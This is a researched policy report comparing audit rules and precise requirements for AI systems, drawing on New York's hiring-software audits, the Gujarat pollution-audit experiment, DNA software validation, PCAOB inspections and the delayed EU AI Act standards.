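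Other parts are harder to apply to AI. The Digital Services Act mostly concerns how a platform treats its users, while an auditor of a frontier AI model may need to find out whether the model can help with a cyberattack, which takes different skills and much deeper access. The EU was also able to draw up a short list of very large platforms, but thousands of employers, banks and hospitals use AI systems, and a regulator can't easily designate them one by one.

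The European audits suggest that a missing pass mark was not the main reason so few New York employers published theirs. The European platforms had no agreed numerical thresholds either, but they published their audits because the Commission had decided that the law applied to them. The comparison is rough, since the platforms are a few very large companies under a powerful regulator.

Neither case can show whether audits without a pass mark make AI systems less harmful. Nobody measured the impact ratios of New York's hiring software before the law took effect, and the employers that published audits chose to do so, so they are a poor sample. In Europe, Solarova and colleagues studied what auditors wrote, so they could not tell whether the audits led to children seeing fewer profiled advertisements. A fair test would also need auditors with secure access to data, clear rules on sampling and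 a regulator that checked the auditors' work. New York had none of these.

Publishing the audits was clearly useful because it let Gerchick and colleagues calculate how much the missing data mattered, the Comptroller find problems that DCWP had overlooked, and Solarova and colleagues see that auditors had interpreted the same duty differently. But it did not quickly lead to enforcement. When their study came out in 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by DCWP under the law.

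## Whether rules for auditors change what they find and report

New York City never tried strict rules for auditors of hiring software, so its experience can't show whether such rules would have made the audits more accurate. The best evidence comes from outside AI, above all from an experiment with pollution auditors in India. A study of DNA software and the inspection records of financial auditors add weaker evidence.

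### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the plant's pollution and reported to the state's pollution control board.

The scheme's audit standard required each audit team to have four members with relevant degrees and to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

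Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report what happened when they and the board tried a different arrangement for two years. They took all 473 plants in two regions that qualified for these audits and moved about half of them, chosen at random, into a reformed system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
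- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of measuring.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

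The other plants kept the old system, and all plants had the same emission limits. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there didn't know this would happen, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports under each system with the plants' actual pollution.

### What the auditors reported

Under the old system, auditors clearly invented many of their figures for airborne particles. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, and that 73% were just within it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found that 59% of the plants exceeded it.

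The pattern was similar, though less extreme, across all the air and water pollutants. These are approximate figures, worked out from Duflo and colleagues' estimates:

| Out of every 100 readings | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85 | 67 |
| Within the limit, according to the colleges | 56 | 62 |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29 | 5 |

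The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them. For airborne particles, auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of plants as just inside the limit, whereas the colleges reported 14%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed one. The reformed system attracting more honest auditors does not explain this difference, because the same people, with the same training and equipment, reported differently when someone else chose them, paid them and checked their work.

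This result strongly supports the case for writing rules on audits first. It also shows that the choice of rules matters, because the old system already had rules on qualifications, workloads and rotation, and its auditors still made up data.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants from both groups again. Plants in the reformed system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network that the four economists belong to, reports a 28% fall.

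But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Both results can be true because a plant can pollute less and still exceed the limit. For example, the limit for biochemical oxygen demand, which measures how much oxygen a plant's waste uses up in the water it enters, was 30 milligrams per litre. Plants whose waste received no further treatment averaged 191, with a standard deviation of 203. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations is about 43 milligrams, which would bring the average plant down to 148, still almost five times the limit.

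Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because of how the board penalized plants. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, and in over 70% of cases where they found one at more than ten times the limit. Very dirty plants therefore had much more to fear from an honest auditor than plants slightly over the limit.

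The average also depends partly on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They found no clear change in air pollution. The evidence that the reforms made auditors more truthful is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they made the air and water cleaner.

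The reforms also didn't change whether plants took part. Roughly 30% of plants in each group filed no audit report in a given year, some because they disputed that the rules applied to them. New York's employers could legally opt out more easily, but rules for auditors can do little about missing audits in either place.

### Four changes at once

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a single package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a higher fee might end up as a kickback to the client. If the researchers had assigned auditors at random but left the fee at 24,000 rupees, the auditors couldn't have afforded to do the work.

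The bonus for accuracy is a partial exception because it began a year after the rest. Reported pollution at plants in the reformed system was falling during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus started, with no matching jump under the old system. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the timing suggests that the bonus had an effect. The checks may also have had an effect of their own, since auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system soon after a college re-measured one of their clients.

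The researchers estimated that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from lower pollution, but they describe these numbers as far from definitive. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors. Gujarat acted on the results. According to J-PAL, since 2015 the board has used software that assigns auditors to plants at random across the state, so neither the auditors nor the board's officials choose who audits whom.

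### A standard for checking DNA software

Changing auditors' incentives helps only if the rules are clear about what auditors should do. Jin and colleagues studied an unclear standard, ASB 018, published in 2020 by the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences. It covers software that analyses mixtures of DNA from several people, such as DNA swabbed from a shoe found at a crime scene.

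The software produces a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how well the DNA fits two explanations: that a suspect contributed to the mixture, or that only other people did. A ratio above 1 supports the first explanation, and a ratio below 1 supports the second. Before using the software in real cases, a forensic laboratory must test it to find out which kinds of sample it can handle. Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits, although they are less independent than the term implies, because the laboratory wants to use the software it is assessing.

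Jin and colleagues compared the standard ASB 018 with five test reports from four US laboratories, totaling more than 280 pages. They concluded that all five reports could count as compliant, but that the laboratories had fallen short of the standard's aims at every stage.

| Stage | What the standard aims for | What laboratories did |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test the software together with the analyst who operates it | Two laboratories left out the analyst's most important judgement |
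| Expectations | Decide in advance what performance is acceptable | Used words such as "high" and "close" without defining them |
| Testing | Test enough samples of enough types | One laboratory checked whether repeated runs agreed by using a single four-person mixture |
| Judgement | Use the failures to set limits on when to use the software | None ruled out any type of DNA sample because of the failures it had seen |
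| Reporting | Give outsiders enough detail to check the results | Described samples as "varying" in their amounts of DNA, often without giving the range |

### How "address" and "consider" let laboratories comply

Much of the trouble comes from two verbs in ASB 018, which requires laboratories to "address" the software's accuracy and precision and to "consider" what happens when an analyst misjudges how many people contributed to a mixture. The analyst has to enter that number before the software can run, and it greatly affects the result.

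Suppose a laboratory takes a DNA mixture from five people, sets the software to assume four, and notes that the likelihood ratio went down. The laboratory has considered the effect of an underestimate, but it hasn't learned how often its analysts make this mistake or how often the mistake clears someone whose DNA is in the sample.

One of the five reports covers a 2021 test of a version of the STRmix software by New York City's medical examiner. Users underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. Several of the resulting errors were false negatives, in which the software pointed away from a true contributor. The laboratories in Palm Beach and Maryland could not have discovered this problem, because they gave the software the true number of contributors, which analysts working on a real crime don't know.

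The layout of the standard makes this easier because one clause covers the software's accuracy and another covers the analyst's inputs. A laboratory can satisfy both without measuring how the inputs affect accuracy. An outsider could tell whether a laboratory had followed a stricter clause, such as this one: "The laboratory's own analysts shall estimate the number of contributors in every test sample, and the laboratory shall report the rate of false negatives that results."

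ASB 018 is also vague about who must do the testing. In Colorado, the laboratory's quality director wrote that the company behind STRmix had submitted the summary and data files for the laboratory's own test. If the company's staff also entered the analysts' estimates, the test is weak evidence of how the laboratory's analysts would perform.

Jin and colleagues advise people who write audit standards to name who must do each task, state the minimum required, and require any preliminary steps. For example, ASB 018 calls for laboratories to test samples like the ones they intend to analyse, but it doesn't require them to record what they intend to analyse. None of the four laboratories recorded this, so outsiders had nothing to compare the test samples against.

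Their advice on pass marks is useful for the dispute over which kind of rule to write first. They think ASB 018 can leave the acceptable error rate to each laboratory, as long as it requires the laboratory to set one definite enough that the software could fail. Maryland's laboratory found false negative rates of up to 16% and concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it had never stated what it expected. If it had committed beforehand to a maximum of 5%, it would have had to restrict its use of the software or explain why not. A laboratory could choose a maximum of 20% to make sure the software passed, but defence lawyers could then challenge that choice openly.

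### How far the DNA study goes

Five reports is a small sample, since the developers of STRmix say that 91 US laboratories use it. Jin and colleagues found only these five in the public repository where laboratories can post them. All five concern STRmix, and laboratories that publish their tests may be more careful than those that don't.

Where the standard's wording was ambiguous, Jin and colleagues chose the interpretation that was easiest to satisfy, because they wanted to know how little a laboratory could do and still comply. A strict assessor might have failed some of these reports. The researchers also had to infer the standard's aims, because the standards board hadn't listed them. Two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve such software, so they have long experience of its weaknesses and perhaps a sceptical view of it.

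Three of the reports are older than ASB 018, and only one, Maryland's from 2024, claims to comply with it. The study therefore can't show that the standard made anyone's testing worse, or measure what it changed. But if laboratories could meet the standard with work they had finished before it existed, the standard didn't require much of them.

### Inspecting financial auditors

A regulator can also check the auditors, as the PCAOB does for firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors review some of a firm's audits for serious deficiencies, meaning cases where the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it.

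The results for the Big Four, the largest audit firms, have fluctuated widely. The rates below come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* and Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026).

| Year of inspection | Big Four audits with serious deficiencies |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
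| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

In the 2025 inspection results, which the PCAOB published in August 2026, the rate was 5% at both Deloitte and EY, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG. The next two firms did far worse, with 33% at Grant Thornton and 34% at BDO.

A company's accounts can be right even if the audit was deficient. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the audit profession, counts 312 inspected audits at the six firms, with an average deficiency rate of 13%, or roughly 40 deficient audits. Only one inspected audit led a company to correct its published accounts. The inspectors mostly found that auditors hadn't done enough work to know whether the accounts were right.

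In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who was a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that inspection explains the fall from 26% to 8%. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14% or 17%, depending on the starting year, and the drop to 8% is much too large to be chance. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% in two years.

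Kramer suspects that the regulator has become more lenient. The SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The previous year's reports on the Big Four all carried the same date, but this year's dates are spread over nine weeks, which might mean that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings. Kramer admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's disciplinary cases fell from 51 to 37 and that its fines halved in 2025, which gives him some indirect support. But inspectors still found problems in a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton, so they hadn't stopped looking. They may have been lenient only with the largest firms, or those firms may have improved.

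The records aren't enough to separate these explanations. The PCAOB inspects all six firms every year, so unlike in Gujarat, there is no comparable group without inspections. The deficiency rate also depends on how strict the inspectors are, which can change with the board. According to PCAOB (2026), an outside advisory council is now discussing a new approach to inspections, which may make future rates harder to compare with these.

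Inspection gives investors their only public figures on how often auditors sign opinions they can't support, which is a clear benefit even if nobody knows how much inspection improves audits.

### AI audits without an outside auditor

Published work on AI audits mostly lacks the features that made a difference in Gujarat. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* covers audits of how the parts of an AI system work together, and how the system fits with its users and other systems. It draws on 58 documents, selected from 4,259 that were screened.

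Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor. Nearly 75% were internal, and developers of the system took part in almost half. More than half of the documents did not specify who the auditor was, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Together, the documents set out to assess 33 different qualities.

Some also repeated the DNA laboratories' mistake of testing the software and drawing conclusions about the whole system. One audit of AI for diagnosing melanoma, a skin cancer, claimed to assess the systems but measured only the accuracy of the models inside them. A model that is accurate on test images can still do harm in a clinic if doctors trust it too much or if their cameras produce different images from those in the test.

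These numbers describe researchers' ideas more than the audit industry. About two-thirds of the documents propose a way to audit rather than apply an existing one. The searches mostly covered academic databases and ended in November 2024, so they missed commercial audits and anything published later. According to the review, a practical reason for relying on insiders is that they are often the only people with access to the data and the model. Regulators of medical devices have solved this problem by giving themselves full access to the systems they audit.

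### Which rules seem to matter

The evidence is strongest for a combination of three rules: the client doesn't choose the auditor, the client doesn't pay the auditor directly, and someone else re-checks a sample of the work. Most rules on independence are narrower. For example, Brundage and colleagues would stop lead auditors of AI companies from owning shares in those companies, but an auditor without shares still wants the client to hire them again next year. India's national rules on environmental audits, from 2025, forbid auditors to have financial or other relationships with the plants they audit. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that plants can still hire their own auditors and that the rules leave fees to later guidelines.

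New York could adapt the Gujarat system to hiring software. Employers would pay a fixed fee to the city, the city would assign an auditor at random, and a second auditor would repeat one audit in five. The second auditor would have to get the records from the vendor again. If it only recalculated the impact ratio from the first auditor's spreadsheet, it would get the same result even if the employer had left out its worst months.

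This would be harder for the most advanced AI systems. Few auditors have the skills, and an auditor may need months to understand one company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. They also think a good reputation may be worth more to auditors in markets with a few large firms, though they add that recent American history shows reputation isn't enough without regulation.

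The DNA study also supports specific wording, though its evidence is weaker and its main strength is a convincing mechanism. An auditor of hiring software could satisfy "The auditor shall consider missing data" by writing one sentence about it. "The auditor shall report how many applicants did not state their sex, and the highest and lowest impact ratios this could produce" would give readers figures. Very rigid rules can turn an audit into a checklist, so it makes sense to write detailed rules only for steps that an auditor has a reason to skip.

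Even the best of these rules depended on legal limits and penalties outside the audit. Gujarat limited pollution by law, and its board could cut off a plant's electricity. The plants most likely to lose power were the ones that cleaned up. New York's law sets no such penalty for a low impact ratio, however accurate the audit.

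## Whether requirements for AI systems can be written precisely and in time

The pollution limits in Gujarat stayed the same throughout the experiment, so auditors always knew what to compare their readings with. Some critics doubt that anyone can write such limits for AI, because AI systems change faster than standards bodies work.

### What goes out of date when AI changes

Manheim and colleagues argue that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year, partly because AI systems gain new abilities. Image generators, for instance, have become better at putting readable text into pictures. A rule against biased language that covered only text generators would now miss some of the systems that can produce such language.

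People also find new uses for the same model, or new ways to access it. A company may first offer a model through a chat window, then let other businesses build products on it or train it further. Testing the model in the chat window won't show how it behaves in those products or after further training.

A model can become more dangerous without changing, and it would still pass every test it passed a year earlier. Manheim and colleagues give the example of a model that can write computer programs but is no help to bioterrorists. If separate biological design software improves, someone may be able to combine the two.

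Finally, test questions can leak to developers. OpenAI had undisclosed access to the questions and many of the answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics test from the research group Epoch AI. Manheim and colleagues point out that such access can invalidate a test even if the developer never trains on the questions. For example, the developer could release whichever version of its model happens to score best.

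Leaks matter most when a test has a pass mark. Suppose a model must answer 80% of a published set of 200 questions correctly, but can answer only 70% of similar questions it has not seen. If it has memorised the answers to 80 of the published questions, it will get those right along with about 84 of the other 120. It will then pass with a score of about 164 out of 200, or 82%.

All four problems affect audit standards too, as these imaginary rules show:

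| What changes | System requirement that fails | Audit rule that fails | Audit rule that still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities | "Text models must not produce slurs" | "Check text models for slurs" | "List the abilities you did not test" |
| Uses | "The chat product must refuse to write malware" | "Test the model through its chat window" | "Test every version that customers can use" |
| Surroundings | "The model must score below 20% on this biology test" | "Audit the model once, before release" | "Repeat the audit when new outside tools could add to the risk" |
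| Secrecy of the test | "The model must score at least 80% on this published test" | "Use this published test" | "Use questions the developer has not seen" |

Manheim and colleagues present these as problems for people who develop audit standards, and their ChatGPT example was about an audit standard. Brundage and colleagues make the same complaint about standards for auditors, which traditionally take years to update, while AI changes within months. Rapid change is therefore a better reason to revise standards often than to write one kind first.

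Some system requirements also last. "The impact ratio must be at least 0.80" describes what happens to applicants, so it applies equally to a paper test from 1978 and a language model from 2026. But new uses can make an auditor's method of measuring the ratio unreliable. Suppose the hiring tool starts to chat with applicants, and 40 of the 100 women withdraw because it tells them they are unlikely to succeed. No men withdraw. The tool selects 42 of the remaining 60 women (70%) and 60 of the 100 men (60%), so the ratio is now 0.86 and the tool passes, even though the same number of women get interviews as when it failed with a ratio of 0.70. The regulator would need to count everyone who started an application, but it could keep the 0.80 threshold.

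### The European timetable

The European Union has made the largest attempt to turn broad legal requirements for AI into detailed standards. A joint committee of CEN and its counterpart for electrical technology, CENELEC, is responsible for writing them as *harmonised standards*, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements.

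The work has taken much longer than planned:

- In May 2023 the Commission requested the standards, with a deadline of April 2025. These dates come from the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the committee's secretary.
- In July 2024 the EU published the final AI Act, 14 months after the request.
- In June 2025, with the first deadline missed, the Commission issued a new request. The committee's timeline gives the new deadline as August 2026.
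- In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on emergency measures, including a way to skip the final vote on a standard.
- On 12 July 2026 they adopted the first of the standards, EN 18286, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.
- On 27 July 2026 the EU's postponement of the duties for high-risk systems took effect, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records. The first of those duties would otherwise have applied six days later.
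- On 14 October 2026 EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

The European Parliament's research service gives the second deadline as August 2025. That date is hard to believe, because it would have left the committee only two months and because August 2025 was an earlier target date for the standards.

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside products that the EU already regulates, such as machinery, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU blamed the postponement on late standards and on member states' slowness in setting up governance and conformity assessment frameworks. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU "only bought (itself) more time" and left the Act's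 excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

Normally, a draft standard goes to a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies and others comment on it, and then to a formal vote. Under the emergency measures of October 2025, a small group of experts would complete six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC could publish without the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version, which the committee would start preparing straight after publication.

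This is close to what critics of static standards ask for, because the first version is meant to be revised. But companies may have to follow a text that the committee already knows has faults.

The measures seem to have sped up the work. In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported that work had accelerated significantly since December. EN 18286 was adopted more than six months before the publication date of 31 January 2027 listed in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the draft, *prEN 18286*. But CEN and CENELEC had wanted the key standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026, and by 21 October only EN 18286 was available.

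The European Commission requested standards in ten areas. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité surveyed published and draft standards in July in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The table combines that survey with the Commission's list and later notices.

| Area | Latest known state |
|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286, cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| Risk management | Draft sent to public enquiry in May 2026 |
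| Cybersecurity | Draft sent to public enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| Logging | Draft sent to public enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency; human oversight; datasets; conformity assessment | In development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy | Separate German project for the draft opened on 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | Shared a draft with accuracy in January 2026; no general draft in the July survey |

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. It refers their developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. Europe's delays are therefore little evidence of whether standards could keep up with the fastest-changing AI systems.

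### What EN 18286 requires

The new standard EN 18286 by itself changes rather little for the people on whom AI systems are used, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything". The standard sets requirements for a company's quality management system, the procedures by which the company controls its own work. It supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which places duties on companies that provide high-risk systems. According to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the draft covered matters such as keeping documents, securing supplies and assigning responsibilities to managers and staff.

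EN 18286 is therefore an organisational requirement, like ISO/IEC 42001, and a vendor that follows it could still sell a biased hiring tool.

The Commission asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 didn't match the Act's, but the committee could still draw on long experience with quality management in other industries. That may be why this standard came first. That order also fits Coglianese and Lazer's view that management rules are easier to use where results are hard to measure.

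### What "appropriate" accuracy means

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A standard could replace that word with a number, but no single number would suit every system. Suppose two programs each screen 1,000 patients for a rare disease that ten of them have.

| | Sick patients found | Healthy patients wrongly flagged | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
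| Program A | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 990 of 1,000 (99.0%) |
| Program B | 9 of 10 | 40 of 990 | 959 of 1,000 (95.9%) |

Program A, which never finds anyone who is ill, would pass a minimum accuracy requirement of 97%, and Program B would fail it. A better rule would set separate minimums for the share of sick patients found and the share of healthy patients correctly cleared. But these minimums would have to depend on how serious the disease is and what happens to a patient after a false alarm, and they would be useless for hiring software.

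The committee's drafts on accuracy are written for all sectors. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body's entry for the earlier draft on accuracy and robustness, describes "high-level horizontal requirements", meaning requirements that apply across sectors, and a method for adapting them to particular fields. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the newer draft, which covers only accuracy, as offering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, also for no particular sector.

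Neither description mentions a numerical threshold, though a short description could leave one out. The example above shows why a single threshold for all sectors would make little sense. The more likely result is a rule on how each developer chooses and justifies its own measure and minimum, as the Joint Research Centre recommended. Such a rule can still be strict if developers must set the minimum before they test, as Jin and colleagues recommend for DNA software.

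The draft on bias is titled "Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems". A standard of that kind could define the impact ratio and require developers to monitor it without setting 0.80 as a sufficient value. Precise criteria are hard to write partly because they involve value judgments. As *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* notes, experts disagree about how to define fairness in a calculation, and whoever writes the criteria has to take a position on that.

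More specialised standards may be more precise. Portail Qualité lists a European draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision, and ISO/IEC drafts on evaluating language software and measuring how well AI classifies items. Judging by their titles, these drafts mainly describe test methods, so someone else would still have to set the pass marks.

Requirements for AI systems involve a trade-off between precision and durability. A requirement for "appropriate accuracy" could still apply after any number of new models, but a developer can't tell from it whether a product is good enough. "At least 90% on this test" is clear, but it could become worthless as soon as the questions leak. Requirements about results for people, measured separately for each use, avoid the worst of both problems, but they take the most work to write because someone has to write them for hiring, medical scans and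 every other use.

### Was the technology to blame for the delay?

The delay in Europe's AI standards does not by itself show that AI changes too fast for fixed requirements, because Europe is also late with standards for products that hardly change. In a newsletter on the delay, Adam Leon Smith points out that the revision of a European cement standard had dragged on for more than a decade. Makers of radio equipment had to plan for expensive outside assessments because the standards for certain cybersecurity duties were not ready until 2025, and makers of medical devices faced similar problems.

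Smith attributes the delay in the AI standards to their number and complexity, limited resources, a tight timetable and the need for agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee. The committee added in a presentation that many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that by spring 2025 the committee had issued a paper on coping with stress from heavy workloads.

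The committee also started work before the law was final. The original request came more than a year before the Act was published, and the committee then had to work to a revised request. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that the committee declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO/IEC. That may have been the right decision if international texts didn't fit the Act, but it left the committee with more to write itself.

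The dates for three of the drafts also fit this explanation. They come from iTeh Standards' catalogue entries for the drafts on quality management, cybersecurity (*prEN 18282*) and logging (*prEN 18229-1*).

| Draft | Due at public enquiry | Sent to public enquiry | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 10 September 2025 | 30 October 2025 | 7 weeks |
| Cybersecurity | 27 August 2025 | 7 May 2026 | 8 months |
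| Logging | 12 February 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 15 months |

If new AI capabilities had been the main obstacle, the cybersecurity draft should have been the most delayed of the three, because attacks on AI systems keep changing. A rule that a system must record what it does depends much less on the newest model. The logging draft was probably late because of its scope. According to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, the committee first planned a single standard to answer five of the Commission's ten requests: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It later split that standard into parts. Three drafts are too few to settle the matter, and the committee may have set some due dates more realistically than others.

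Technology did play some part. Smith says the Commission asked for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art", meaning that there was no established good practice to write down. The European record offers some evidence of this problem, and a few more years of research should help with it, for example by finding good ways to measure robustness. There is very little evidence in the record that the right measure changes with every new model, which waiting wouldn't solve.

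The first harmonised standard took about three years and five months from request to citation. A company can release several generations of a model in that time, so developers may not care which explanation for the delay is right. But the cause matters for deciding what to do. If slow procedure is the cause, the remedies are more staff, a narrower scope and earlier publication, and Mueller and Yoo argue that standards can be responsive if the people who write them treat the work as urgent.

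The European delays aren't a reason to write audit standards first either, because the same committee's standard on conformity assessment was also unfinished in July 2026.

### How to tell whether a standard worked

Even a precise standard that arrives on time might achieve nothing. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) proposes a way to find out whether a standard has had an effect. Julia Lane, a professor emerita at New York University, wrote the report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), though it doesn't necessarily represent NIST's views.

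Lane defines a standard's effect as the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second of these directly, so an evaluator needs a comparison group. Here are invented average impact ratios for two groups of hiring software vendors:

| | Before the standard | One year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors that adopted it | 0.80 | 0.86 | +0.06 |
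| Vendors that did not | 0.70 | 0.74 | +0.04 |

Ratios rose by 0.06 at the vendors that followed the standard, but they also rose by 0.04 at the vendors that ignored it, perhaps because customers had started to ask about bias. Comparing the two groups only after a year would overstate the standard's effect at 0.12, because most of that gap existed beforehand. Subtracting the smaller rise from the larger gives an estimated effect of 0.02. Economists call this method *difference in differences*, and it works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the standard.

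That condition is hard to meet when standards are voluntary. Careful vendors are more likely to adopt a standard, and they might have improved faster even without it. Lane lists several other ways to build a comparison, such as matching each adopter with a similar company or comparing companies just above and just below an eligibility cutoff. Random assignment would be more convincing but can be extremely expensive.

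Lane would also have evaluators track each step by which a standard is supposed to work. Experts put in time, a committee publishes a document, companies adopt it, and only then can it reduce errors or increase trust. If nothing improves, tracking these steps can show whether the standard was bad or companies didn't use it. Adoption is difficult to measure, though downloads, surveys and companies' published documents provide some clues. Many AI products follow several standards at once, which also makes it hard to isolate the effect of one.

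Nobody has yet applied this method to an AI standard, and Lane found very little research on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals. She attributes the lack of research partly to poor data and partly to a habit of treating publication as the goal.

Lane suggests that a standard could be compared with a different standard instead of with no standard, so an evaluator could compare vendors that must reach a pass mark with vendors that must only undergo a well-regulated audit. Either comparison needs measurements from before the rules apply. New York never collected these for its hiring software, and researchers have until December 2027 to collect them for hiring software in Europe.

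## Who should write the standards: industry, academics, regulators or a standing board

Who writes a standard affects how strict it is and whether anyone follows it. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build the most advanced AI models, published a report on how outsiders assess those models. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, describes how the company's own models should behave. A group of researchers wrote STREAM, a reporting standard that lists what developers should disclose about tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. The table compares these with two European rules.

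| Author | Audit standard | System requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments | OpenAI's Model Spec |
| Academics and other researchers | STREAM | No good example |
| Regulators and legislators | The European Commission's rules for audits of very large online platforms | The EU's ban on "nudification" apps |

Some of these fit their cells only loosely. The Forum says its report describes "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards", and the report leaves out broader AI auditing and checks on legal compliance. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators would fit the same cell about as well. STREAM covers only the reporting part of an audit, and developers can apply it to tests they ran themselves. Academics often suggest requirements for AI systems, such as performing at least as well as a human would, but it's hard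 to find one that developers commonly follow.

### Industry

Companies know a lot about how tests of their models go wrong. The Forum advises assessors to repeat a developer's tests when a result is surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A small mistake could matter if a model scored 48% against its developer's limit of 50%, and the Forum notes that slight changes to a prompt or the model's settings can shift results. It also warns that a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon. Anyone writing an audit standard could use this advice.

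The Forum describes three jobs for outside assessors: confirming the developer's own work, testing the model with their own methods, and supplying skills and staff the developer lacks. An assessor doing the third job may design a test for the developer, which is useful but isn't an audit, because someone else would still have to check the test.

The companies' self-interest shows in the control they keep over assessments. In the Forum's account, developers bring in assessors "where appropriate" and judge what timing and depth would be most informative. The Forum lists independence of judgement among the marks of a good assessment, but the old pollution audits in Gujarat also relied on it, and auditors whom the plants had chosen and paid fabricated many of their readings.

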